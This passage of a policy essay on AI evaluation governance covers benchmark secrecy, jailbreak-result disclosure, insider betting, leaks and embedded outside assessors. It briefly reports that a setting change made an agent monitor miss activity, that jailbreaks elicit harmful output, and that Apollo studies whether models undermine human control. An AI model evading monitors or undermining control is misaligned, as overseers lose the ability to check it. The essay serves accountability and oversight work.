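Locking the answers doesn't control how people make their attempts, either. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten First Proof questions and disclosed that for some of them its staff had picked the best of a few. Picking the best attempt is reasonable when the aim is to find a proof, but it makes the result a less useful measure of how often the model succeeds by itself. To measure that, the organisers would also need a rule on attempts and human help.

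### Which questions to hold back

A benchmark in year-round use can't be kept secret until a single date, so its makers usually hide some of the questions for as long as it is used. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to test whether hiding questions brings scores closer to what customers get.

In the simulation, six AI companies compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds. Each company's model has a level in each of six skills, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. The 13 benchmarks and the customer groups all weight these skills differently. The companies can't see the benchmarks' weights, but they learn from their scores which skills to invest in. Either a language model or a set of simple rules makes the companies' decisions, depending on the run.

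Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark matches best. When they switched all 13 benchmarks from public to private questions, the gap shrank on ten and grew on three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three grew in all ten runs with a language model. With simple rules, the gap shrank on nine benchmarks and grew on four.

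The reason is that the private questions in the simulation test a slightly different mix of skills. Suppose a model scores 60 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning, and the public version of a medical test is 65 percent knowledge and 35 percent reasoning. The model's score is

0.65 × 60 + 0.35 × 80 = 67.

If the private version is half knowledge and half reasoning, the score is 70, even though the model hasn't changed and is no more useful to a doctor. If 67 already overstated what the doctor would get, 70 overstates it more.

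These results depend heavily on choices Dave and colleagues made by hand. When they started the simulation with a benchmark of specialist expertise, the clinical and legal tests never got worse in the runs with simple rules. They present the work as a source of hypotheses and say it does not predict how any real market will behave.

Their control is more informative. When the private questions tested exactly the same mix of skills as the public ones, each benchmark's gap grew in 40 to 70 percent of runs, which is close to chance. In this simulation, secrecy alone had no consistent effect, and the changed mix of skills accounted for nearly all of the change in the gaps. But because the simulation treats memorised answers as one of the things that change the mix, it can't show how well hiding questions protects against memorisation, which is the main reason to hide them.

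Benchmark makers should choose the hidden questions at random from the same pool as the public ones, as Epoch did for part of FrontierMath, so that both sets test about the same skills. If they can't, they should at least publish how many questions in each set test each skill.

### Secret questions, public procedures

Secrecy protects a test's validity, but it also shields the owner from correction. To address this, Esposito and Zhang would hide the questions in current use but publish who runs the test, how they choose the question writers, how they check for contamination, and when they retire old questions.

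They support this with a model of how a benchmark wears out. In simplified form,

validity next year = (1 − δ) × validity this year + A

where δ is the share of its validity that the test loses in a year and A is what new questions add. If both stay the same, validity settles at A/δ. Suppose the owner adds 15 points a year. If private questions lose 20 percent of their value each year, validity settles at 75. If public questions lose 50 percent, it settles at 30, and the owner would need to add 37.5 points a year to keep it at 75.

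New questions also get more expensive as models improve, because fewer people can write ones that are hard enough. Esposito and Zhang use pay data from micro1, a company that hires professionals to train and test AI models. The premium people earned over their usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

However, the model assumes its main conclusion. It leaves out the errors that readers might find in published questions, so publishing can only do harm. Those errors can be numerous, as on FrontierMath, where 42 percent of the problems were faulty. Procedures that look good on paper might not have caught them, since Epoch already had reviewers and published an estimate of the error rate.

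Part of the remedy is to publish some of a benchmark's secret problems after a set period. If Epoch had released a random 60 of its 350 problems after the first year, about 25 would have been faulty. Readers might have missed half of those and still seen that something was badly wrong. At the rates Epoch advertised, replacing the 60 problems would have cost between $18,000 and $60,000. Since few people will check hard problems for free, the benchmark's owner should also pay reviewers who had no part in writing it and let them publish the error rate they find.

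Evaluators have good reason to hide questions that are still in use, but much less reason to hide the error rate, the funders or the scoring rules, because knowing these doesn't help a developer train on the answers.

### When the results are dangerous too

Publishing the questions from a test of dangerous behaviour can do harm outside the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how MLCommons, a consortium that makes AI benchmarks, decides what to release. The benchmark measures how often known jailbreaks get eight AI models to produce harmful content.

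| Information | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade, and how much worse it does under attack | Everyone |
| Results for each type of harm, pooled across all eight models | Everyone |
| Scoring rules and the automated judge's error rates | Everyone |
| Attack prompts, code and the judge's exact settings | Authorised reviewers |
| Each model's results for each type of harm | Authorised reviewers, for now |

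MLCommons treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm it could realistically cause. Releasing the attack prompts could help criminals, and it could let developers train their models to refuse those particular prompts without making the models safer in general.

MLCommons withholds the results in the last row of the table for a different reason. A member organisation argued that MLCommons had a duty to be accurate with results this sensitive, and MLCommons agreed to publish them only with margins of error. It can't do that yet, because the automated judge makes too many mistakes and each type of harm has only 24 starting prompts. If a model failed a fifth of 24 independent prompts, the margin would be about 16 percentage points either way, before counting the judge's mistakes.

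Maple and colleagues also vary what they disclose by subject. For weapons of mass harm, they expect never to publish more than pooled results. For child sexual exploitation, they plan to name models eventually, because child-safety experts told them this would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

This is a good example of secrecy with stated reasons and, for some of the results, a condition for ending it. The checking is its weak point, because a member organisation did the only review of the attack code that Maple and colleagues mention, and their co-authors include staff of Microsoft, Nvidia and Google DeepMind. A review by someone outside the consortium would be more convincing.

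### Attempts, access logs and bets

While a test is in use, its owner should report how many times each developer has tried it, which Arena still doesn't do for private variants. A line such as "best of 12 attempts, median 66 percent" would be enough, and the owner can wait until the model is released to publish it.

The owner should also log who opens the questions and when. This takes little effort, and courts already require something similar in patent cases. The other side's experts read secret source code on supervised computers, where every visit is logged and no copies can be taken away (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Google's access records helped prosecutors build the AlphaRaccoon case but didn't prevent the bets, so someone has to read the logs before a scandal happens.

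Companies and evaluators should forbid their staff to bet on inside information, as OpenAI does. The ban should also cover question writers, graders and contractors, and prohibit tipping off friends. It would barely interfere with anyone's work, because nobody's job requires betting on their employer's launch date. Enforcement is harder because the accounts are anonymous, but the risk of dismissal will deter well-paid people.

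Outside evaluators need the same rule because they may learn a model's scores and release date weeks before the public does. Anthropic already says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, but an evaluator without shares could still bet on the launch. Charnock and colleagues say that a developer shouldn't pay evaluators according to what they find. A bet creates the same temptation to skew findings, though the money comes from other bettors.

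### After a leak

When questions leak, the owner should say so quickly, rescore every model that the leak might have helped, and retire the test if the damage is too great. Anthropic did the first two for its own models on BrowseComp, and OpenAI recommended against using SWE-bench Verified after finding that models could reproduce its answers. This causes some embarrassment and means old and new scores are no longer comparable. Leaving the old scores online with a clear label keeps the history without misleading anyone.

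A test's owner should decide in advance what would trigger its retirement. The owner could promise to retire the test once models do better on the exposed questions than on the hidden ones by a stated margin. Without such a rule, a company that owns a test can find fault with it whenever that suits the company. A rule made a year earlier would have spared OpenAI the suspicion that it did this when it dropped SWE-bench Verified.

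If a company relied on a leaked safety test when it decided to release a model, it should also retest the model with new questions and tell any regulator that received the old result.

### Outside assessors: who may redact, delay or veto

It is easier to trust that a company is meeting all these duties when someone outside it can check. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside an AI company with access to its systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues describe the first such assessment. In March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents.

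The METR evaluator found that changing a single setting made Anthropic's software mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitoring missed it. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to find without knowing Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed another of the flaws within 24 hours. These findings are good evidence that assessors can find technical problems. They are weaker evidence of what happens when assessors find something that could delay a profitable release, because Anthropic had every reason to want these flaws fixed.

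Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to longer assessments on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, announcing assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Access | Length | Company's power over the report |
|---|---|---|---|
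| Proposal by Charnock and colleagues | Equal to that of the company's own risk staff | Continuous | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| Anthropic's terms for METR | Employee-like, for six people | Ongoing | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| OpenAI's terms | A scope agreed with each assessor | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic can't block METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still require redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). How much that limit on Anthropic matters depends on how broadly it uses redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

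Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting companies redact material that is legally privileged, confidential to others, or sensitive for security or business, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The exemption for commercially sensitive material needs the most scrutiny, because almost any bad finding could drive customers away. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that the assessor tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions.

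METR already tells readers about redactions and private evidence in its reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing important to its conclusions was redacted except where noted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the private evidence the reviewers used, including five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report. Readers still can't see this evidence, but they know that it exists and that somebody outside the company has read it.

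In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version included a central estimate just below two and a caveat that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate but left out the uncertainty, an omission that only someone with access to both versions could have noticed. Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence behind it.

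Some developers may accept assessors only if the developers can block publication. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a company block the findings but still require the assessor to announce that the review took place, with its purpose and dates. They recommend against letting companies block reports, and a report is clearly better than none. But the announcement would help somewhat. In Dye's model, companies can hide bad news because outsiders can't tell whether they have anything to disclose, and the announcement would show that they do. If readers know that METR spent three months reviewing a company and that the company then blocked the report, they will assume the worst.

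Delaying a report can have the same effect as vetoing it if the report comes out after the decision it was meant to inform. Suppose an assessor finishes in February, the company releases its model in March, and the public reads the findings in April. The company may need a few weeks to fix a security flaw, but the contract should limit the delay and let the assessor announce that a report is awaiting publication.

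Companies can also be selective about when they invite assessors. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may commission more reviews when it expects good results, and that a developer that knows the date of a review can prepare for it. They prefer that assessors be present continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. This takes staff time on both sides, and qualified assessors are scarce.

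### Disputes over scope and independence

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the pilot because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

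Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

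It is too early to say who is right about the scope. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, and the dispute became public within three weeks. Under a stricter confidentiality agreement, the public might have seen only a reassuring report at the end. Every assessor should ask for this right, and granting it does little harm to an honest company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out in advance what its staff will assess, what it expects to publish and the conditions they will work under.

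Independence is a separate problem. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

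Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors could disclose their social ties, rotate between companies, and have colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. They could also wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed; some senior American bank examiners must wait a year. A complete ban on ties would leave hardly anyone qualified. These remedies would not stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement. Preventing that would probably require a law. Until there is one, a company that dismisses its assessors at least has to do so publicly.

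### Protecting the people who talk

Outside testers also need protection from the company whose systems they test. Charnock and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, a promise in the contract that the company won't sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Many companies already make similar promises to people who look for security flaws. The scope is hard to define, because a tester who finds something unexpected may have to go beyond the original plan to investigate it.

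The contract should also preserve any right to report serious dangers to the authorities, and specify what happens if a court demands the assessor's records. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, so companies have some reason to fear written findings.

Employees are more exposed, as a dispute at OpenAI showed. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

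The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides could be partly right. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still send it a document that company policy forbids sharing, or use the wrong channel. A company that gives outside evaluators access needs rules about what they receive. The public statements don't establish what the researchers shared or how, so readers can't judge whether dismissing them was fair.

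The effect on other employees depends less on who was right. Charnock and colleagues value interviews because staff know things that aren't documented, but warn that employees may censor themselves in front of assessors. Someone who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving an assessor will probably hesitate to volunteer a concern.

A written rule would help both sides. Staff should be free to answer an assessor's questions within the agreed scope, over a secure channel that the company provides. If the company wants to withhold something, it should tell the assessor and explain why, so that employees don't have to guess. OpenAI's November protocols include a section on discussions with employees. If a company later accuses someone of sharing too much, the investigators should ask the assessor what it requested.
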